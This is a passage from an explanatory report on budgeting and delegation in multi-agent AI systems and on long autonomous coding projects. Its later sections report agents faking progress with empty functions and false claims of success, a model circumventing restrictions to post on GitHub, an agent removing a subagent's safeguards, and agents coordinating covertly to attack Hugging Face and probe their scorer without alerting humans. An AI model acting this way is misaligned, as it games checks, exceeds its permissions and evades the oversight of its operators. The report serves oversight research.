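Checking only the tokens an agent gives its children would not keep the total within B, because the agent also uses tokens itself. A parent with 100,000 tokens could give all of them to its children and still use 100,000. If every agent did this, each level of the tree could use 100,000, and a tree with five levels below the first agent could use 600,000. Ye and Tan suggest holding back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, for coordination and unexpected needs.

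Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, put the parent's own spending into the rule. If agent A has a budget of B_A, spends c_A itself and gives its children budgets B₁ to B_k, then

c_A + B₁ + … + B_k ≤ B_A

This is the conservation rule. The proof that it protects the whole tree starts at the bottom. An agent with no children spends at most its own budget. Now take an agent whose children have all kept their subtrees within budget, and let T stand for the total that an agent and everything below it spends. Then

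T_A = c_A + T₁ + … + T_k ≤ c_A + B₁ + … + B_k ≤ B_A

The first inequality holds because each child's subtree stayed within its budget, and the second is the rule. The same step applies to A's parent, and so on up to the first agent. The result holds for any tree shape and any number of retries, as long as every retry draws on the same budget.

The parent agent's own share of the budget is easy to leave out by mistake. Talluri and colleagues illustrate the rule with an example in which three helpers together receive all 30 of the parent's iterations and all 100 of its calls. This passes a check that counts only the helpers' budgets, but it leaves the parent unable to take a step of its own.

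A system that plans its whole tree in advance can check the rule before the first model call. The proof assumes that the amount of budget each tool call uses is fixed. When the amounts vary, the bound holds only on average, although large overruns are unlikely if there is a maximum amount each step can use. The proof also assumes that every agent stops at its own limit. But the program Talluri and colleagues describe checks before each iteration whether the agent has already reached its limit, so an agent with a few tokens left can still begin a call that exceeds it.

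### Dividing 100,000 tokens

Suppose the firm gives the website agent 100,000 tokens for one morning. The agent starts three subagents, which check the certificates, read the error logs and test the payment form. The log reader starts its own subagent to search the archive. The table shows how many thousand tokens each agent has left.

| Event | Parent | Certificates | Logs | Archive | Payments | Spent | Total |
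| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The morning begins | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Parent starts three subagents | 25 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Log reader starts the archive search | 25 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Certificate check spends 15 and returns 10 | 35 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 100 |
| Payment test spends 20 and fails | 35 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 100 |
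| Parent pays for a retry | 15 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 100 |
| All the work ends | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 91 | 100 |

The total never changes, because each event only moves tokens from one column to another. Without the refund from the certificate check, the parent would have had only 5,000 tokens left after allocating tokens to the retry. If the scaffold had given the retry a fresh 20,000 tokens, the tree could have used 120,000. A limit of 100,000 tokens per run would have allowed these six runs, including the retry, to use 600,000 in total.

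Splitting the work doesn't increase a token budget shared by the whole tree, but it can fit more steps into that budget, so the budget limits steps only loosely. If a scaffold resends the whole history with each call, later steps in a run use more tokens than early ones. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. A run of 50 steps processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens, while five runs of ten steps process only 275,000 in total. The long run's budget would cover 23 short ones, or 230 steps, if the short runs didn't need the earlier history.

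### Moving an allowance instead of copying it

A budget inside a program is a number, and programs often copy numbers. If a parent tells three subagents that 60,000 tokens remain, each may plan to spend all 60,000. Checking a shared balance doesn't necessarily prevent overspending, because all three may check it before any has recorded its spending.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this mistake with three subagents that shared a budget of 0.06 cents. Each subagent checked that the balance would cover an estimated cost of 0.031 cents, called the model, and recorded the actual cost when the answer arrived. While the first subagent waited for its answer, the other two checked the same unchanged balance and made their calls. Each call cost 0.023 cents, so together they spent 0.069 cents, which exceeded the budget.

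One remedy is a lock, which lets only one subagent at a time check the remaining budget and reserve part of it. The second subagent then sees a budget that already excludes the first one's share. The other remedy is to transfer the parent's budget to the subagents. The program divides it into separate parts, gives each subagent one and removes the original, so no two agents ever hold the same part.

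Khan built the second remedy in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget, spends it twice or lets a parent use it after handing it over. A program may lose an unspent budget by accident, but that can only reduce spending.

| How the program handled the budget | Budget (cents) | Trials that overspent | Calls made per trial | Average spent (cents) |
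| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, with no lock | 0.06 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 0.069 |
| Shared, with a lock, in Python | 0.06 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 0.023 |
| Shared, with a lock, in Rust | 0.06 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Split and moved, in Rust | 0.06 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Split and moved, in Rust | 0.10 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 0.069 |

The Rust program with a lock spent so little because it used a much shorter prompt. The model's settings made its answers almost identical from trial to trial, so each set of 30 trials is closer to one demonstration repeated than to 30 independent results. Khan accepts this and doesn't use a significance test to support the claim.

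A locked counter prevented overspending as well as a moved budget did, and with a budget of 0.06 cents it got more done. Splitting that budget three ways gave each subagent 0.02 cents, less than the estimated cost of a call, so none of them could start. Khan's version has the advantage that a programmer cannot forget the lock, because the faulty program won't compile. Few developers can use that protection today, since none of the 21 projects Khan surveyed is written in Rust.

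A shared pool avoids leaving money unused in allowances too small to be useful, but it favours the agents that ask first. When Khan ran four subagents on a shared budget of five cents, they stayed within it, but one made 11 calls and another only two. Ye and Tan combine the two approaches by giving each agent a fixed allowance and returning whatever it doesn't spend to a common pool.

### Overruns in real projects

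Khan also compiled a catalogue of budget problems that users and developers had reported on GitHub between 2023 and April 2026. Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and kept the 21 that offered a budget setting or had a report whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan then searched those projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. These were 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

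A second person sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments and feature requests without seeing Khan's labels. Their agreement was high, at 0.837 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the count of 63 comes from a separate grouping, so the score supports it only indirectly. Khan warns that the line between an overrun and a feature request depends partly on convention.

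The catalogue sorts all 110 reports, including those that are not confirmed overruns, by cause:

| Cause | Reports | Frameworks affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Context that kept growing | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplied costs | 13 | 5 |
| Missing or broken budget features | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
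| Provider settings that the software ignored | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

These categories are less reliable than the other labels. Agreement on the cause was only 0.44, partly because one incident can have several causes. Still, only a tenth of the reports are mainly about delegation, while about a quarter are about retry loops. Most of the catalogue therefore describes runaway costs that can occur without a spawn tree. A whole-tree budget would limit the damage with or without one, because it counts spending whatever the cause.

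The reported losses were mostly modest. The largest was about \$2,150, and one Claude Code user lost \$235 in four days because the agent was stuck in a loop, compacting its context. Developers often fixed a bug within days, but Khan found no case of anyone preventing an overrun before a user paid for it. Bug reports would rarely record a prevented overrun, though, because the user would have no loss to report.

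Khan's catalogue is good evidence that overruns recur across independent projects, but Khan makes no claim about how common they are, because the search favoured projects that had them. As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found relevant reports in 12. Only one person labelled those reports, often from the title and first comment alone.

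### Charging before or after a call

A scaffold gets a call's token count only when the call ends. If it deducts the tokens from the budget then, it can stop the next call but not the one that broke the limit. Ye and Tan acknowledge this weakness, and it appeared in their own test, where three agents shared 100,000 tokens for each of 50 research topics. They report no violations of the conservation rule, meaning that the allowances always added up correctly. But one agent with a 40,000-token allowance used 56,000 tokens before the system stopped it.

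Such overruns can be much larger. Khan's catalogue includes a single model call that used up to 2 million tokens. Running agents in parallel adds to this risk. If 20 subagents share a balance and each starts a 10,000-token call just before the balance runs out, they could overspend by nearly 200,000 tokens.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, describes a Python library that reduces the problem by capping the length of each response at the number of tokens left in the budget. This prevents a long response from exceeding the budget, but a long prompt still can.

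Reserving the cost before the call closes that gap. The scaffold sets aside the most that the call could cost:

reserved cost = input price × estimated input tokens + output price × maximum output tokens

Before each call, the scaffold reserves enough tokens for the prompt and the longest allowed answer, and it blocks the call if the budget can't cover both. Suppose a subagent has 20,000 tokens left and wants to send a 6,000-token prompt with a maximum answer of 4,000. The scaffold reserves 10,000 tokens, the call uses 7,500, and the scaffold returns the other 2,500. If the subagent had only 5,000 tokens left, the scaffold would block the call. A scaffold that deducted tokens only after each call would allow it because the balance was still positive, and the subagent could overspend by up to 5,000 tokens.

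Khan tested several tools for enforcing a two-cent budget on an agent that kept retrying a failed task. With five existing tools, the agent overspent in all 30 trials. Three of them capped the number of steps or turns, which doesn't limit spending, and the other two tracked money but checked it only after each call. With Khan's Rust program, which reserved money in advance, the agent never overspent. A four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates also prevented overspending, so the benefit came from reserving in advance rather than from Rust. In a separate test with more varied model answers, Khan's program had no overruns or mistaken refusals in 160 trials.

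### What reservation costs

A safe estimate is usually too high. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and a mean of 6.2 times. On a prepaid account, 1,000 sessions a day costing 50 cents each would tie up about \$3,000. A method that learns from past calls cut the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought it close to 1, but added about one to two seconds to each call.

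High estimates give a safety margin that protects a firm's bill, but they also stop an agent before it has used its budget. In one of Khan's tests, an agent with 40 tasks and a budget of five cents completed 22 calls and then had the other 18 refused. It had spent 4.04 cents, leaving almost a fifth of the budget.

Ye and Tan compared two groups of agents on 70 programming problems. One group had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on what remained. The other had no token limit and up to six rounds. The first group used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the second. Its success rate was 52.9%, compared with 60.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Because the first group used only 7% of its token budget on average, the cap on rounds and the updates probably reduced token use more than the budget did.

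### Tokens that the budget cannot see

Some models reason in text that the user never sees but the provider charges for. Khan puts these reasoning tokens at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. The usual setting for maximum output doesn't reliably limit them, so a reservation based on it may be far too small. Khan recommends first setting the provider's own limit on reasoning and reserving enough money to cover that full amount, with the session budget as a second safeguard.

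The scaffold also needs accurate usage reports from the provider to enforce a whole-tree budget. Khan cited bug reports of missing or wrong usage figures, and simulated the consequences using data from real calls. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions overspent. When it reported a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun in that case to 23%, but more than half of the sessions still overspent.

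### Enlarging the allowance

Concordat takes a child's allowance out of the parent's budget, as the conservation rule requires. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If a parent with 100,000 tokens gave a child −10,000, the subtraction left the parent with 110,000. The two balances still added up to 100,000, so a check on the total would have passed, yet the parent could spend more than the firm had allowed. Sikaroudi fixed this in version 0.0.4, along with another bug that let agents keep running after their dollar budget ran out.

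The proof by Talluri and colleagues excludes this case because it allows only whole numbers from zero upwards, and Khan's program stores budgets in a form that can't be negative. The rule therefore needs allowances that add up correctly and can't fall below zero, enforced by code that the agent can't access.

A more basic difficulty is deciding where the tree begins. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that limits how much information an agent and its helpers can draw from a database, with one account shared among them. A new fact requested by a helper counts against the limit as if the parent had asked for it, but a fact the parent has already obtained doesn't count again. A person must approve every helper. But a second task started by the same user gets a separate account, so the first task's limit doesn't apply to it.

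The website agent has the same gap, because its schedule starts a new tree with a fresh 100,000 tokens every morning. To limit the year's work, the firm would have to treat the schedule as the root of the tree and have each morning's run draw on a single annual allowance. The budget would also have to count more than tokens, since the monitoring script uses none.

Khan's design has a similar limitation, because any code with permission to create a budget can create another one. It also works only within a single running program. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) extends the idea of moving allowances so that it works across separate programs that may crash and restart.

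### What developers can use today

Most of the common tools for building agents still limit each run rather than the whole tree. Ye and Tan compared eight of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. All eight could cap iterations and running time. Seven fully supported token limits, and LangGraph partly supported them. According to Ye and Tan, none offered a cost budget or a rule for dividing a budget among helpers.

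Their comparison understates the range of options. It leaves out Anthropic's kit, whose spending cap includes subagents' spending. It also finds no cost budget in Amazon Bedrock, whereas Khan reports that Bedrock can cut off service when a session reaches its spending limit. Developers can also add a shared budget themselves. Connecting Khan's program to an existing Rust framework took about 40 lines of code.

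OpenAI and Anthropic also let customers set spending limits for an organisation or a workspace. The provider enforces these limits on its own servers, so a bug in the customer's code can't let an agent avoid them. They also cover successive trees, because each day's run draws on the same account. But they can't divide the money among the agents in a session, or limit an agent's total spending across several providers. If the website agent got stuck in a loop, it could use up the limit and stop every other agent on the account.

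## Whether a long aim survives being cut into short pieces

The Towers of Hanoi experiment showed that a series of short calls can complete a long task when a person supplies the procedure and every step is alike. Most long work doesn't meet those conditions, and errors, lost context or poor coordination could ruin it before it produces anything useful. The best evidence that such work can succeed when split into short calls comes from three large software projects in 2026. Each account comes from someone at a company that sells coding agents, and such companies have less reason to write about projects that went badly.

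### A compiler built in 2,000 sessions

A C compiler translates code written in C into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch at Anthropic. Each agent ran in an endless loop that restarted it whenever a session ended. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under \$20,000, or about \$10 a session. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor.

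Every session started in a fresh container, with no context from earlier ones. No agent directed the others. Each agent picked what looked like the next most obvious problem, claimed it by saving a small text file in a shared folder, and merged its changes into the shared code when it finished. Agents in later sessions could learn the state of the work from progress files.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, reasoning that agents with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. The tests also divided the work, because each agent could take a different failing one. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If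 the kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it broke, the test could narrow the selection. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop this, but couldn't get the agents to fix several remaining weaknesses. The compiler produces slower code than GCC does with all its optimizations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He thought that AI automates implementation, which makes design more important.

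### A browser built by planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, left more of the planning to agents. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the project began with a single agent, which wrote a plan for a web browser and was repeatedly prompted to keep going. The agent lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was nowhere near finished.

Cursor next tried a group of equal agents that coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

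The design that worked arranged the agents in a tree. A root planner holds the user's whole instruction and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide their parts again. Each worker receives only its own task. When a worker finishes, the planner that requested the task gets a note covering what the worker did, any concerns, and any departures from the plan. Most agents therefore never receive the long aim. The system wrote over a million lines of browser code in about a week. In a separate project, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another.

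Operators could stop a run but not steer it, so they rewrote the instructions between runs. They had to do this after the first version of the browser settled on a structure that could not have grown into a full browser. During a run, the agents got feedback from the Rust compiler, published web standards and reference screenshots.

How well the browser worked is disputed. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reported failed automatic checks and dozens of compiler errors. Cursor had deliberately tolerated small errors because, when it required every change to be perfect, a single typo could stop hundreds of agents. In a demonstration for Willison a week later (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026), the browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly and without JavaScript, which one of the agents had switched off.

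Cursor wanted to know whether such a system could work for days without drifting from its task. According to Fortune (2026), the company's own researchers found that the answer was "mostly yes". The agents drifted in one respect. They were told to build a browser from scratch but used an existing page-layout library, because the instructions didn't specify which parts they had to write themselves.

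### Translating Bun

The most convincing of the three is the project described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Sumner, its creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust in 11 days, which cost about \$165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

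Sumner planned the stages. In three hours of discussion, Sumner and Claude produced a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started on all 1,448. The work was divided into about 50 workflows. Most were loops over similar items, such as files to translate, failing tests or the some 16,000 compiler errors. In a typical loop, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once.

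The project depended on Bun's existing tests, which made over a million checks. They were written in a language that Bun runs, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

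For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and changed the loops when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code disrupted each other's unsaved work. Later, agents told to get the code to compile replaced faulty functions with empty ones. A new rule for the reviewing agents stopped this within hours.

The translation introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One of them shows how an intention can get lost between runs. The translated code used 64 as a placeholder for the size of a block of memory. A comment noted that a later phase would supply the proper value, but none did, and the tests did not catch the mistake. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit.

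Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) examined an installed copy and found the version number of a then-unreleased version of Bun, which supports the claim.

### When dividing the work hurts

None of these projects compared divided work with the same work left whole. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on shorter tasks. It tested a single agent against four kinds of team, with the same tools, prompts and limit on total iterations. In one kind, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. The others had a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both.

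| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, from worst to best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the best team in financial analysis succeeded 63.1% of the time. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking supplies that everyone could already see,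 and a third to the crafting. The team's extra messages used up budget that the single agent could spend on reasoning.

Across all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. Adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The evidence on fixing software and command-line work is thin, with only 20 tasks per test, and the models were older than those in the three large projects. The study also divided work among agents running at the same time, not across successive runs. But a handover note has the same weakness as a message between agents, because both compress a long history into a short text.

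Kim and colleagues classify errors using a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which groups 14 ways multi-agent systems fail into poor specification, misalignment between agents and inadequate verification. The large projects had problems of all three kinds. Sumner's instruction to make the code compile allowed empty functions, Carlini's agents overwrote each other's fixes, and Cursor's first agent declared success without checking. In each case a person noticed the problem and changed the system.

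### Research with no test to pass

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that no program could check. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, \$3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

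The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors', but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed course again, though it had about 110 hours left. It argued in its paper that no detector of the intended kind could work. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

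The agents also followed some instructions less closely as the runs went on, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to compaction. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. A simple script could have checked the length, but nothing in the scaffold enforced the limit.

A software bug provided a rough test of whether interrupted context caused these failures. It forced 14 session resets in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some context each time, but the two papers were about equally bad. This is weak evidence, since there were only two runs and they were on different questions, but it suggests that poor judgement did more damage than the interruptions. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a restart loop, failed in similar ways, although it used up its \$3,000 in just over two days.

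The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team plans to repeat the tests with stronger models.

### Why the software projects held together

The software projects had a target that a program could check, parts that agents could work on separately, and a fixed written description of the goal. Bun had all three, since the old code defined exactly what the new code should do. The browser's agents could consult published standards. A research question is harder to specify in advance, because a good researcher changes the plan as results come in.

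Having a checkable target seems to matter most. Carlini's agents had no shared master plan. When they reached the Linux kernel, they ran out of separate parts to work on, but a better test let them make progress again. The next run can see from a failing test what to fix. Kirgis and colleagues used AI reviews that listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents gave both similar weight.

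Differences between the models may explain some of the gap. Sumner used Fable 5, whereas Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, partly because Anthropic limits Fable 5's abilities in AI research. But their earlier experiment, in which an agent using an older model built and released an iPhone app, suggests that the type of work matters too.

### What this means for the limit

A simple model shows why checks help a chain of short runs. Suppose each run of the website agent repairs a fraction f of the faults it inherits and adds an average of e new ones. If E is the number of faults at the start, the number at the end is

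(1 − f)E + e

The number of faults stops growing when repairs match new faults, at E = e/f. With e = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the site settles at an average of half a fault, however many runs follow. With no repairs, 300 runs leave about 30 faults. Cursor's browser behaved like the first case, with a small but steady rate of errors. Faults that no test detects, such as the placeholder in Bun, keep accumulating.

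A per-episode limit probably restricts an agent more when its progress can't be checked automatically. An attempt to win someone's trust over several months gives few clear signals, so a run that inherits a mistaken note from an earlier run may build on the mistake. An agent trying to raise an account balance can check the balance every day, whether the money comes from honest trading or fraud. The limit offers less protection in that case, and it would also offer less in research if AI reviewers became reliable enough to guide the work.

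This is still an inference. The research agents failed with time and money left, so their results don't show that shorter runs would have made them worse.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give the same model the same task and the same total compute, once in a single long run and once in many capped runs. For example, 10 million tokens could be split into 100 capped runs of 100,000 tokens each, with notes carried between them. Rereading the notes would count against the total. The long run would outgrow its context window and need compaction, so the researchers would have to report how often that happened.

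Software projects would suit this experiment because researchers could show the agents the automatic tests in half of the trials and use them only for scoring in the other half, which would change the feedback but not the work. Open-ended research would need expert graders who didn't know which version produced each paper. Some of the capped trials should start from a plan written by a person, to separate the harm done by interruptions from the harm done by dividing the work poorly. Each version would need many repetitions, since a single early mistake can determine the outcome of a run.

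If the capped runs kept up with the long run only when the agents could see the tests, the limit would offer real protection in work that is hard to check. If they kept up whether or not the agents could see the tests, the limit would offer little protection in any of this work. The capped runs might do better than the long run, since Cursor still needs periodic fresh starts to keep its agents from drifting.

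## Whether agents extend their own reach without being asked

In the compiler, browser and Bun projects, people wrote the loops that kept the work going. If agents also extend their own reach without being asked, a per-episode limit could fail even on a task the operator meant to be short.

Agents can take initiative to very different degrees:

| Degree of initiative | What the website agent would do |
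| --- | --- |
| Instructed delegation | Start three subagents because the firm told it to |
| Chosen delegation | Decide for itself to use a tool for starting subagents |
| Outlasting work | Choose to leave something running after its own episode ends |
| Unauthorized extension | Coordinate with other agents, or carry on working, where the firm has not allowed it |

The scale measures how much initiative an agent takes, not how much harm it does. Codex showed only instructed delegation when it started subagents on request, while proactive settings encourage chosen delegation. The scripts that ran endlessly in *Agents of Chaos* are a mild case of outlasting work, because a person had asked for the monitoring. The AI Scientist came closer to unauthorized extension when it tried to lengthen its own time limit, though only to finish an experiment it was supposed to run.

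### Delegation in an accounting test

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models delegate when they have the choice. The benchmark has 160 tasks, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, across ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the criteria for marking each one. A model's score is the average share of the criteria its answers meet.

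Eight models attempted the tasks in two scaffolds. One was a plain agent loop. The other, modelled on the scaffold of the finance company Ramp, also let the model start subagents, which could read files but not change them. Each run had a limit of 500 steps and 5 million tokens, and the scaffold cancelled any active subagents when the tokens ran out. The test could therefore show whether a model chose to delegate, but not whether delegated work would continue after the run hit its token limit.

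| Model | Runs with subagents | Subagents per task | Score in plain loop | Score in Ramp scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | 42.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | 48.0% | 50.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 69% | 2.3–3.2 | 40.8% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | 52.6% | 49.8% |
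| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | 32.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | 24.4% | 25.3% |

Given the same tasks and tools, Claude Fable 5 delegated about seven times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen3.5. When it delegated, it started about 5.5 subagents on average. Yet it scored slightly lower than in the plain loop. Only Grok 4.5's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Benchek and colleagues conclude that heavy delegation reflects a model's preference rather than a gain in performance.

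That conclusion is reasonable for these tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. The Ramp scaffold also blocked repeated tool calls and checked each call before running it, so Grok's gain could have come from those features. An average can also hide tasks where subagents helped and others where they did harm. Giving a model a tool for starting subagents mildly encourages it to use the tool, so even the 89% figure shows little about what a model would do if its instructions discouraged delegation.

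The models usually stopped before using their full budget. In a separate test with the plain loop and a budget of \$50 a task, Claude Fable 5 spent an average of \$32.36 and Muse Spark 1.1 spent \$5.25. The budget limited at most 17% of any model's runs.

### A model that kept trying

Clearer cases of agents extending their reach without permission come from a model that OpenAI trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way to continue.

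In one internal test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were for participants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have kept it off GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

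One set of instructions described the forbidden step as part of the model's task. Nothing in the account suggests that the model took the step to gain a presence on GitHub for later use. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to do this better kept the new model within its instructions for longer. Some apparent initiative may therefore come from a forgotten restriction, although the model sometimes wrote that it was working around a control.

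OpenAI paused internal access, added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed earlier cases with the new safeguards, the remaining failures were minor. In one, the model started a second coding agent to use a project-tracking tool and ran it with a setting that removed the usual safeguards, although the task did not require that setting.

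### The message board

OpenAI wrote on 20 July that, since restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention in its internal use of one model. A week earlier, agents in the company's cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents that read the transcripts made errors, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was misleading.

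Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but some of them, mostly those with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

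Most agents never reached the message board. The 1,200 that used it were 6% of the total even if OpenAI launched only 20,000. But agents that reached the board readily took up its projects. Of the 533 that were active there during the attack and had arrived at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined in. One agent declined because it judged the activity malicious, and others limited what they did, but such concerns rarely changed much. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

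METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the tests were scored rather than to steal the answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained that way, although OpenAI was not running such a check.

An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found these motives, with many agents having several:

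| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The two leading motives also overlap, since an agent might want old records to find out how the scorer had treated them.

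About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also ran with reduced safeguards. The incident therefore can't show how often a released product would behave this way, although the remaining agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

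### How the aim passed between runs

The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and much more budget left. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second then directed work by hundreds of others. The investigators estimate that it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active.

This was a chain of the kind described earlier. The agents created the state carried between runs by writing notes and assignments, but OpenAI had already started the second run and given it a budget. The agents extended their reach by connecting runs that people had launched. An agent with no tool for starting subagents can therefore still find helpers if other agents that it can reach are already running.

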